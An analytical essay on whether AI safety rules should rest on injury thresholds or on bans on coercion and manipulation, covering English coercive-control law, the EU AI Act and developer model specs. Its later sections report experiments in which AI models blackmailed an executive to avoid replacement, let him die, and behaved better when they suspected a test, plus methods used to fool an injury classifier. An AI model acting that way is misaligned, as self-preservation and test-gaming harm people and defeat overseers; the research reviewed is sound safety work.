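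Condition 1 requires only that one acceptable way of living remain, so an agent could remove all the others. London and Heidari call the condition relatively weak and rely on Condition 2 for stronger protection, but Condition 2 protects only options that no other option beats. Suppose a tenant could stay where she is, move in with her sister or rent across town, and staying is best for every one of her goals. The agent may then spoil both alternatives without breaking either condition. If she later loses her home for some unrelated reason, she has nowhere to go, and well before that she has good reason not to quarrel with the agent. Applying the test again wouldn't help, because it would take her reduced freedom as the new starting point.

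The minimums can also change. London and Heidari let the minimum θ depend on a person's characteristics, because some people with profound disabilities could never reach the usual level of certain capabilities. This is humane, but if a system recalculates θ whenever someone's abilities change, it lowers the standard for anyone whose abilities decline. That might include a tenant who has relied on the agent so long that she can no longer manage her own affairs.

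The model covers a single moment and treats v as fixed. It distinguishes a person's considered values from passing preferences, so an agent can't justify its actions by citing the person's impulse. But the test would not detect a system that changed the person's considered values over a year, and neither would a formula for harm.

Condition 2 also forbids too much. A landlord who lawfully evicts a tenant for years of unpaid rent takes away a home that may be central to the tenant's life. The condition makes no exception for someone with a right to impose such a restriction; only the definition of coercion does. Checking the condition would also require a reliable estimate of each person's values, and London and Heidari expect mistakes about those values to be common. An agent could ask people what they value, but a system trying to acquire their flats should not be the one asking.

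### Dropping injury in English law

English criminal law is a test case for what happens when lawmakers stop requiring injury. In 2005 a woman took her own life after her husband had abused her for years, mostly psychologically but with some violence. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter and inflicting grievous bodily harm. The trial judge stopped the case before it reached a jury, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in *R v D* (2006), better known as *R v Dhaliwal*.

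The Court of Appeal had to decide whether psychological injury short of a recognized psychiatric illness could be "bodily harm" under an 1861 statute. Earlier decisions had extended the term to psychiatric illness but not to emotions such as fear and distress, and the prosecution wanted to extend it further. The court considered itself bound by those decisions, and added that the change would make the law uncertain and cause more disputes between medical experts.

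The existing rule required a diagnosis, which gave lawyers a clear question, but medical experts had already disagreed about the answer. A clinical psychologist found features of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder but not enough for a diagnosis. One psychiatrist diagnosed a depressive disorder, and another found no identifiable illness. None of them had been able to interview the woman. The judges also quoted a consultee of the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, who thought the overlap between mental health and illness was too large a gray area for this legal purpose.

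The case failed partly because of the definition and partly because of how prosecutors argued it. The Court of Appeal said the case would have gone ahead if they had relied only on the psychiatrist who diagnosed depression. They had also declined to argue that the husband's final assault was itself a significant cause of the death, although the trial judge had seen some force in that argument.

In the same year another court considered a man who had cut off a woman's ponytail without her consent. According to the judgment, which Crimeline (2013) reproduces, she had no cuts to her scalp, and the defense argued that distress alone wasn't bodily harm. The court held that cutting her hair could be actual bodily harm because hair is part of the body. Losing a ponytail could therefore count as bodily harm even though years of fear without a diagnosis could not. This is hard to defend as a ranking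 of how badly people suffer, but it follows from a rule based on harm to the body.

Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 created the offense of controlling or coercive behavior toward a partner or family member. It requires no injury or diagnosis. The behavior must be repeated or continuous, and it must have a "serious effect" on the victim, meaning that she either fears violence on at least two occasions or suffers serious alarm or distress that has a substantial adverse effect on her usual day-to-day activities. The offender must also know, or ought to know, that the behavior will have this effect. An honest but unreasonable belief that it won't is therefore no excuse, though it could have been one under Bybee's reading of the American torture statute.

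This law would very likely have covered much of what the woman in *Dhaliwal* went through, since the psychologist concluded from her diary that she lived in fear of physical violence. But it still depends partly on how the behavior affects the victim. Someone who has obeyed for so long that she no longer feels alarmed and regards her restricted life as normal may not meet the test. A single effective threat may not meet it either. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 is closer to a pure rule about conduct. As the Office for National Statistics summarizes it, the Act lists controlling or coercive behavior as abuse in its own right, alongside economic and psychological abuse, but the list only defines abuse and doesn't create a new crime for each item.

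*Coercive control offences have almost doubled in the past year* (Jacques, 2019) reports that offenses recorded by police in England and Wales under the 2015 law rose from 9,053 in the year to March 2018 to 17,616 a year later. It adds that official statisticians called such increases common for new offenses. *Number of offences involving coercive behaviour revealed* (Dawlish Today) gives more recent figures for one force, Devon and Cornwall Police, which recorded 667 offenses in 2023, 780 in 2024 and 987 in 2025. Better recognition by victims and police could explain much of the growth, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

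Charges are much rarer. Swansea Bay News' *Local forces top the table*, published almost ten years after the law passed, reported the two largest improvements in charge rates in England and Wales. The share of recorded offenses that led to a charge or summons rose in a year from 4.05% to 8.65% in Dyfed-Powys and from 10.11% to 11.16% in South Wales, but it fell at many other forces. Even at these two forces, about nine in ten recorded offenses led to no charge. The definition may partly explain this, but so may witnesses withdrawing and the difficulty of proving what happened inside a home, which also affect assault cases.

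Cases like *Dhaliwal* remain unusual. Black Country Radio's *Police report shows first domestic abuse suicide case involving under 18s* reported 17 cases in five years in which prosecutors brought domestic abuse charges after a victim's suicide. Three of them involved investigations into possible manslaughter.

An AI developer with complete logs could use them to check whether a rule about conduct was broken. The logs wouldn't be enough if the rule also required a serious effect, because they wouldn't show, for example, whether a tenant had stopped sleeping.

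### Blocked warnings and disputed values

A rule against threats will sometimes block messages that people need, such as a warning that unpaid rent can lead to eviction. Employers, schools and lenders also rely on legitimate sanctions, and a crude checker could easily classify "pay by Friday or we will charge the late fee in your contract" as extortion.

Even a good checker for coercion would block many legitimate messages, because real threats are rare. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 messages are coercive, and a checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would stop 90 threats and 999 legitimate messages, or about eleven for each threat. An injury check can raise false alarms too, but it is usually easier to judge whether an action could break someone's arm than whether someone was entitled to something.

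The designer can reduce the burden of checking without weakening the rule. Landlords, lenders and courts already use standard notices for many sanctions, and an agent could send an approved notice without further checks. It could rewrite other flagged messages to leave out the demand, or ask a person to decide. A day's delay matters little for a letter about rent but would matter more for a gas leak warning, though such a warning shouldn't contain a demand that benefits the system.

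Disagreement about values is harder to resolve through design. Two countries may give tenants different rights, and a landlord and a tenant may disagree about what the same lease allows. Someone has to choose, and the choice favors one side. An injury threshold doesn't avoid this, because whoever sets it has decided, once and where few people will notice, that fear doesn't count as harm. A rule about entitlements reopens the dispute in each case, which is expensive, but it gives tenants a specific decision they can challenge.

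### Replacing the injury threshold or adding to it

Designers would be mistaken to replace the injury threshold with a rule against coercion, because people can suffer serious injuries without anyone coercing them.

| What the agent does | Injury threshold alone | Coercion rule alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives careless advice about a heater that would poison a tenant | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
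| Bluffs with a threat that scares tenants into leaving unhurt | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Sends an honest notice about arrears | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Reads a tenant's diary without her knowledge | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The table assumes that both checks work and that the injury threshold counts only expected physical or psychiatric damage. The diary shows that two rules may not be enough and that the agent also needs one about access.

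The effect of these rules depends on how they are combined. Edwards argues that a harm principle is compatible with other limits on criminal law, so someone can hold that the state may punish an act only if it is wrong and punishing it would prevent harm. Each added condition narrows what a legislature may forbid. Section 76 has this form, since prosecutors must prove both the coercive behavior and its serious effect, and an offender goes free if either is unproven. Requiring both makes sense when the penalty is up to five years in prison. An AI system doesn't face prison, so its designer can forbid any action that fails either test. Each test then catches actions the other misses, but the false alarms from both also add up.

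The injury threshold is most useful as a minimum protection that no benefit or agreement can override. It is relatively easy to test, and it works even when the designer has misjudged what somebody is entitled to. Even when an action would not cause that level of injury, a limit on means would forbid the agent to threaten people with less than they are entitled to, use unrelated leverage against them, or worsen their alternatives to gain a bargaining advantage. This limit doesn't need a severity threshold, because an agent has no legitimate use for wrongful threats, however small.

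The two rules together prohibit some justified coercion. Police and prison officers sometimes have a right to threaten people, and in *Gäfgen* an officer made an unlawful threat hoping to save a child. A housing agent has no comparable need. If a system could prevent a worse injury only by threatening someone, both rules would still let it refuse and call a person with the authority to decide.

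## How harm is defined in rules for AI systems

Existing rules for AI systems range from a pure injury threshold to flat bans on particular kinds of treatment. The purest injury threshold comes from a research project on fan fiction.

### Stories without injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for continuing stories built by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth that introduced no physical injury to any character. One language model proposed sentences. A second model, the classifier, scored each sentence for injury, and the system rejected any that scored too high.

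The team defined injury somewhat arbitrarily, because they were studying reliability and not harm. They wanted a kind of failure that non-experts could recognize and label consistently, and many other definitions would have worked. Theirs excluded hurt feelings and lost money.

The team hoped to build a filter that would hold up when somebody searched for its mistakes. Contractors wrote passages in which a character got hurt but the classifier's score stayed low. The team trained the classifier on those passages, then on computer-generated paraphrases and on passages that contractors wrote using a tool that suggested word changes to lower the score. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, someone tells a stubborn character to look at his hand and adds that it's his only one. A reader can tell that he has lost the other, though the passage contains no word for an injury.

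The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from an average of 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The passages that still got through were generally milder, but the researchers could write ones with direct injuries. On about 100,000 ordinary passages, however, the original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries. A developer who tested only on ordinary passages would have thought both versions nearly perfect, although a contractor could typically fool either one in under an hour.

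The final classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, which on the ordinary set meant roughly ten for every injury it caught. Raters still preferred the filtered sentences 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality, because the system could always try another sentence. This is encouraging for a coercion check, since a housing agent that can redraft a flagged message loses little unless the tenant needed the information that the check blocked.

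Redwood's definition would allow a sentence in which a man tells his wife that she will never see her children again if she leaves him. That was harmless in the experiment because the rule applied to text about invented people. The project shows how well a team could enforce an injury threshold against people looking for gaps, but not what a system would do to real people under that threshold, because the story generator had no goal that hurting or frightening anyone would serve.

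### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices. In the 2021 draft, the first ban covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". It would not have covered a system that tricked people out of their savings unless the system also caused, or was likely to cause, such harm.

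The final version replaced those words with "significant harm". Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, applies this to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The ban therefore covered more kinds of harm but added a minimum severity. Legislators also extended the ban on subliminal techniques to manipulative and deceptive ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the final ban into four conditions:

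- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- the distorted behavior causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

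All four conditions must hold, and a plausible causal link must connect them. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to start from them.

Article 5's threshold is in some ways much better than those that courts applied to teachers and interrogators, because it doesn't require anyone to have intended harm. The Commission says the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people on its own, for instance because manipulation won approval during training from human feedback. Such a system would escape Judge Gaston's test of malice and Jay Bybee's test of specific intent. Article 5 also covers harm that is only likely and harm to third parties, and the recital adds harm that builds up over time.

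The Commission doesn't count a technique as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. That seems fair to a company that did its best, but the precautions don't help the people its system manipulated.

Most of the Commission's examples of prohibited systems end in grave damage. In one, a well-being chatbot pushes users to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. In another, a companion app makes users so dependent that some become suicidal. The prohibition does not generally cover "bruises or temporary discomfort" that have no significant or lasting consequences. This exception is close to the "temporary pain" that Gaston allowed in 1837. However, the Commission tells regulators to take more account of such injuries when the victims are children, when there are many of them,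 or when other harms come with them. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, while short-term, reversible effects may not unless they happen often.

### A lie and a threat that could pass

Suppose the housing agent tells a tenant that her building will have no heating from January. It's a lie, but she believes it and moves to a flat just as good as her old one. The first three conditions hold because the provider used an AI system, the system deceived her, and she made a decision she would not otherwise have made. The fourth almost certainly fails, because a week of packing and a move to a comparable flat don't amount to significant harm. Repeating the lie to 10,000 tenants would increase the scale, which the Commission treats as relevant, but the combined harm would still be fairly small if nobody ended up much worse off.

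An honest threat might fail the third condition as well. The Commission describes an informed decision as one made with an understanding of the options and their risks and benefits. A tenant who hears that the agent will give her a bad reference unless she leaves understands her options, but she no longer has an acceptable one.

A regulator could answer that the Commission says material distortion involves "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception", and that the recital covers techniques people notice but can't resist. A second ban in Article 5, which may fit better, forbids exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique. If the threatened tenant lived in extreme poverty, the agent could be exploiting that. But this ban has the same harm condition, so whether it applied would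 also depend on what happened to her after she gave in.

That condition is hard to derive from the European Commission's own reasons for the ban. The Commission bases the ban on autonomy and human dignity, and on the Kantian idea of protecting people from systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". The agent used the tenant as a tool whether her new flat was good or bad, so if the wrong lies in being used, the quality of the flat shouldn't determine whether the law applies.

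Lawful advertisers would have some protection from the ban even if Article 5 had no harm threshold. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and the Commission also exempts lawful persuasion. Defenders of the threshold usually argue that without it the ban would cover ordinary advertising and nobody would know what was legal, but the argument about advertising is weak because these protections are separate from the threshold.

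The Act never defines "significant harm". The Commission's guidance lists considerations that regulators must weigh case by case, including severity, context, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how long the effects last. The Commission concedes that psychological harm is harder to measure. A company's lawyer might well find it easier to tell whether a chatbot lied than whether the resulting distress was significant.

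A better defense of Article 5 is that other laws also prohibit manipulation. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited misleading and aggressive selling since 2005. According to the Commission, a regulator enforcing it has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction, not that it injured anyone. The lie about the heating would probably violate the directive if the landlord is a company. So an EU rule against manipulation has worked without an injury threshold for two decades, and it hasn't put an end to advertising. Article 5 adds a much heavier penalty for the worst cases, and it makes sense to reserve that penalty for serious harm.

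This argument justifies the threshold only when other laws cover what it leaves out. The directive covers businesses dealing with consumers, so it wouldn't help a worker whose employer's AI system deceived him into resigning. And a developer who used Article 5 as an AI system's only harm constraint would leave out the directive's protections.

### Practices banned without proof of harm

Most of Article 5 doesn't depend on significant harm at all.

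| Practice | What must be true for the ban to apply |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| Scoring people on social behavior or personality | The score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or based on data from an unrelated context |
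| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping | No harm required |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | No harm required, but medical and safety uses are exempt |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | The person has not explicitly consented |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, announced that members had approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) says the ban starts on December 2 and targets "non-consensual sexual and intimate content" and child sexual abuse material. According to the wording given in Jarovsky's newsletter *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban covers realistic images, video or audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict the person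 in a sexual act, unless the person has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

The words "harm" and "injury" don't appear in the consent clause. A woman who never learns that somebody made such a picture of her is in much the same position as the homeowner whose bed a stranger napped in, but the law still treats her as wronged. The evidence is also simpler because the question is whether she agreed, so psychiatrists don't need to argue over a diagnosis as they did in *R v Dhaliwal*.

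A consent rule doesn't eliminate the problem of coercion. Consent has to be "freely given", so if a man tells his girlfriend to agree or he will leave her without a place to live, a regulator has to decide whether her agreement was free. This raises the question about entitlements and acceptable alternatives again, in a narrower set of cases. The rule also covers only realistic material, so it would not cover a humiliating cartoon of a colleague, and a system that profited from humiliating people would have an incentive to produce such cartoons.

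Legislators could impose a flat ban here because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a realistic naked picture of someone without their consent. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make a wrongful threat either, but teachers, doctors and shopkeepers all have good reasons to influence people.

### Deaths and dollars

By contrast, American state laws on the most capable models focus on deaths, serious injuries and property damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 or more people, or at least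 $1 billion in damage.

California's definition also requires the catastrophe to come about in one of three ways. The model must have given expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, escaped its developer's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

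California's legislators considered that an AI system might coerce people, since their definition includes extortion, but they counted coercion only when it causes enormous damage. A model that extorted $20,000 from each of 60,000 people would cause losses of $1.2 billion, which would meet the definition if the state treated the scheme as one incident. A model that threatened the same 60,000 people to keep them from voting would not meet it unless people were hurt or property was lost, and neither would one that frightened a whole city's tenants into giving up their leases without compensation.

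Defining a catastrophe by the number of deaths or dollars lost is reasonable in the California act, which mostly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Developers need to know which dangers their assessments have to cover, and numerical thresholds are about as clear as such a rule can get. The act doesn't set out everything a model may do, and extorting $20,000 from one person is still a crime in California, whatever the act counts as a catastrophe. The figures would become dangerous only if a developer used them to define harm for the model itself. Something like that happened in 2002, when a legal opinion about the outer limit of a torture statute became guidance within a day for the people holding Abu Zubaydah.

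Companies can define extreme risks without referring to casualties. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "harmful manipulation" beside weapons and cyberattacks, and describes it as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". This definition requires no deaths or financial loss, but it does require scale, so it doesn't cover an agent that manipulates one tenant. Microsoft is also describing an ability to look for in a model rather than an act the model must refuse.

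### Kinds of harm and limits on means

Anthropic's approach to assessing harm, published in 2025, lists five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and effects on individual autonomy. The last, an unusual inclusion, covers people's freedom to make their own decisions, so the agent's threat would count as a harm even if the tenant's new flat was perfect. But Anthropic's staff use the framework to weigh harms against each other and against benefits when they set policies. It doesn't forbid anything by itself, and a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh a loss of autonomy.

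Fearnley and colleagues, who described how safety engineering has concentrated on physical harm, want it to cover psychological harm as well. They advise against including systemic harms, such as an AI system reinforcing existing inequalities, because current safety methods have no practical way to deal with them. They have a point, since a safety engineer has to say what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and can hardly do that for a gradual change in a whole society.

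Their proposal would protect a tenant who developed panic attacks after the agent threatened her. It would do less for one who was upset for an afternoon, signed and recovered. Yet their objection to systemic harms doesn't apply to threats. A threat is a single event with an identifiable victim, and it usually appears in the agent's messages. An engineer could treat a threat, like a gas leak, as something that must not happen, without estimating how much distress it would cause.

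Developers' published rules for their models come closer to this. The absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution wouldn't protect the tenant, because they concern disasters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, illegitimate seizures of extreme power, and the sexual abuse of children. But elsewhere, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. They also set protections for users that a business deploying Claude can't switch off. One is that Claude won't manipulate users against their interests, for example through threats or false urgency.

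The phrase "against their interests" brings back a little of the harm test, because a provider might argue that a move to an equally good flat wasn't against the tenant's interests. Neither the broader rule about legitimate means nor the constitution's demanding standards of honesty allows that argument, and the honesty standards would rule out the lie about the heating. If the agent is negotiating for the landlord, the tenant may be the other party rather than a user, but Askell and colleagues still expect Claude to be honest and considerate toward her. The constitution therefore opposes manipulation and threats whatever the damage, though it relies mainly on the model's judgment rather than on the short list of things the model must never do.

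OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts manipulation higher up, among the red lines it opens with. In one of them the company promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy", or for eroding participation in civic life. This red line doesn't require injury or loss. The wording leaves it unclear whether manipulation has to be targeted or large in scale, though a message written to influence one particular tenant is surely targeted. The red line doesn't name coercion, but threatening someone out of her home would undermine her autonomy on any ordinary reading.

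The red line is the company's promise about how people may use its models. In the same document, the instructions that the models themselves can never override were "mostly prohibitive" rules against contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm, breaking laws or undermining the order of authority among instructions. A threat that amounts to extortion would break the rule about laws, but a lawful but unfair threat, such as threatening to give a truthful bad reference, might not break any of these rules.

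OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values and treats harm and agency separately. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". An agent that frightened a tenant into moving to an equally good flat would do reasonably well at minimizing harm and badly at facilitating agency. Separating the two values is a good idea because nobody then has to show that a loss of choice is also an injury.

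However, the two values may not have equal force. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on supporting agency as a set of defaults, which users and businesses can change in OpenAI's system. This is sensible when a user wants the model to book the cheapest flight and stop asking. It would be much less sensible if a housing provider could switch off the model's concern for the agency of somebody else's tenant, who would then have to rely on the red line against manipulation.

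In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the new version keeps the same red lines but explains the purpose of the highest-level rules with less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. Mowshowitz thinks this change is bad, but it probably helps slightly against coercion, since many threats are illegal and few are physical. Under the new version, models also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This would stop an agent from passing a tenant's file to a debt collector so that the collector could frighten her, at least if the agent recognizes what it is doing.

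OpenAI also warns against overprotective models. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency too. The model may point out what a user might regret about sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. This is close to London and Heidari's view of paternalism.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. This matters more for rules about agency than for rules about injury. A model clearly shouldn't blackmail a user, but it is less obvious whether an agent may mention, in a friendly message about moving, that the landlord has been thinking of raising the rent. A model has to learn such distinctions from examples, because the phrase "undermining human autonomy" isn't enough to decide these cases.

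Publishing a rule does not guarantee that models follow it. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

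## Experiments on AI systems and records of their use

In most tests of whether AI systems pressure people, researchers give a model a goal that pressure would help it reach, let it choose its methods, and record what it writes.

### Nine experiments on manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong in trying to get around a person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt works and the person believes or does something against their own interests. Someone who sees through a guilt trip has suffered process harm but no outcome harm.

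The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the US, the UK or India). Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. About a third, the control group, read cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. Under explicit steering, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

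Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or by using part of a small bonus to support a campaign group, invest in the fund they had chosen, or pay toward a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

| Share of participants who | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
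|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Moved most of their money to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Put much more into the fund they already preferred | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Invested some of their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up some of their bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

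The rows on changed views include only people whose starting position made that change possible. The largest effect was on people who already preferred the fund the model was promoting. Their odds of putting much more into it were 4.76 times the control group's under explicit steering and 3.53 times under non-explicit steering. The odds ratios for changing sides on a policy were 2.10 and 1.83, respectively.

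The model did worst in health, where non-explicit steering was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Participants found the health conversations repetitive and unhelpful, possibly because of the model's safeguards on medical topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India differed from the other two countries on most measures, so a developer can't assume that results from one country will hold in another.

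The effect sizes measure the advantage of a biased conversation over biased cards, which isn't the same as the effect of manipulation, because a chat, unlike a card, can answer a person's questions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", and suggest that in finance the conversation may simply have helped people engage with the technical details. An extra group talking to a model that used only evidence and sound argument would have shown how much of the effect came from manipulation.

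### More manipulation, about the same success

To measure process harm, the researchers had a second model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around someone, and sowing doubt about the person's own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

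If cues were spread randomly across replies, a participant who received five replies would have had an 84% chance of seeing at least one cue under explicit steering and a 37% chance under non-explicit steering. The real figures are probably lower, because cues tend to cluster in the same conversations, but the gap is still large. Yet 49% of participants changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

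One explanation is that some cues put people off. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it attacked other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions in the participants' lives. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The count of cues is also uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with lay raters no more often than chance, and with the model only slightly more often.

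Explicit steering did work significantly better on some measures in the other two subjects. It got more people to switch supplements and to put more money into a fund they already preferred. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so the evidence that more manipulation doesn't mean more success comes mainly from the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues conclude only that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how well they work.

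Under a rule that counts only how many people changed sides, the model that used manipulative cues in 30% of its replies looks hardly worse than the one that used them in 9%. A regulator also couldn't show that the model had changed any particular participant's mind, since 31% of the control group changed sides after reading cards. The manipulation would not have met an injury threshold or violated the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which requires significant harm. In the policy experiments, the most that an American participant could expect to lose was a $3 bonus.

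A rule based only on cues has the opposite weakness. It would have prevented little of the influence, because the model changed nearly as many minds when it used few cues. This is a serious gap if the judging model missed subtler tricks, but not if the remaining influence was honest persuasion. But a developer can count cues before releasing a model, while many outcomes appear only later.

None of the eight cues is a threat. Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion separately, so their study provides almost no evidence about it.

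### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested coercion more directly. The researchers placed 16 models in the role of Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails then showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that Kyle, an executive, planned to replace Alex at five that afternoon with a model that shared it. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

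The researchers closed off alternatives to blackmail by specifying that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. The team ran the scenario 100 times with each model. They then repeated it without the conflict over goals, in a version where the new model would do the same job better.

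| Model | Blackmail rate, replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate, replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed Kyle when the scenario contained neither a replacement nor a conflict, so finding someone's secrets was not enough to make a model blackmail them.

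The blackmail coerces Kyle without injuring him. He can cancel the replacement and keep his secret, and a filter that checked for bodily or psychiatric damage would probably have let the email through. A filter that checked for explicit threats might also have missed some of the messages. Claude Sonnet 3.6, for instance, wrote that Kyle had "personal considerations" deserving careful thought, and noted in its reasoning that this wording preserved deniability. In another run, it emailed Kyle's wife about the affair while posing as an automated security system, without threatening Kyle.

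These models weren't working under an injury threshold, so they weren't exploiting one, and many of them would have crossed it. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. DeepSeek-R1 canceled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%.

Some models were much less likely to let Kyle die than to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed him in 79% of runs and left him to die in 22%, while GPT-4.5 did so in 67% and 7%. The scenarios differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but this is the pattern to expect if safety training has taught a model more about injury than about threats.

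The researchers also added three lines to Claude Opus 4's instructions, telling it not to jeopardize human safety, not to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage, and not to disclose confidential information outside the company. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs, so directly prohibiting this form of coercion greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

### How artificial is the test?

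Anthropic's researchers concede most of the obvious objections. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. The scenario offered a choice between blackmail and failure, but an agent in a real company would usually have other options. It also mentioned the affair right next to the plan to replace the model, and a model trained on fiction may treat such a detail as important to the plot.

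Given these objections, the 96% figure cannot be read as a forecast. The objections are much weaker against the claim that safety training had failed to rule out blackmail, because one scenario in which a model resorts to it is enough to establish that. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic knew of no case of such blackmail outside a test.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real before it acted, in 500 runs. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they think they are being tested, but it is not conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior.

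The finding also complicates later tests, because a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested can pass without being safe. Anthropic withheld full results on these scenarios when it released Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior to carry over to real situations.

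### Later models

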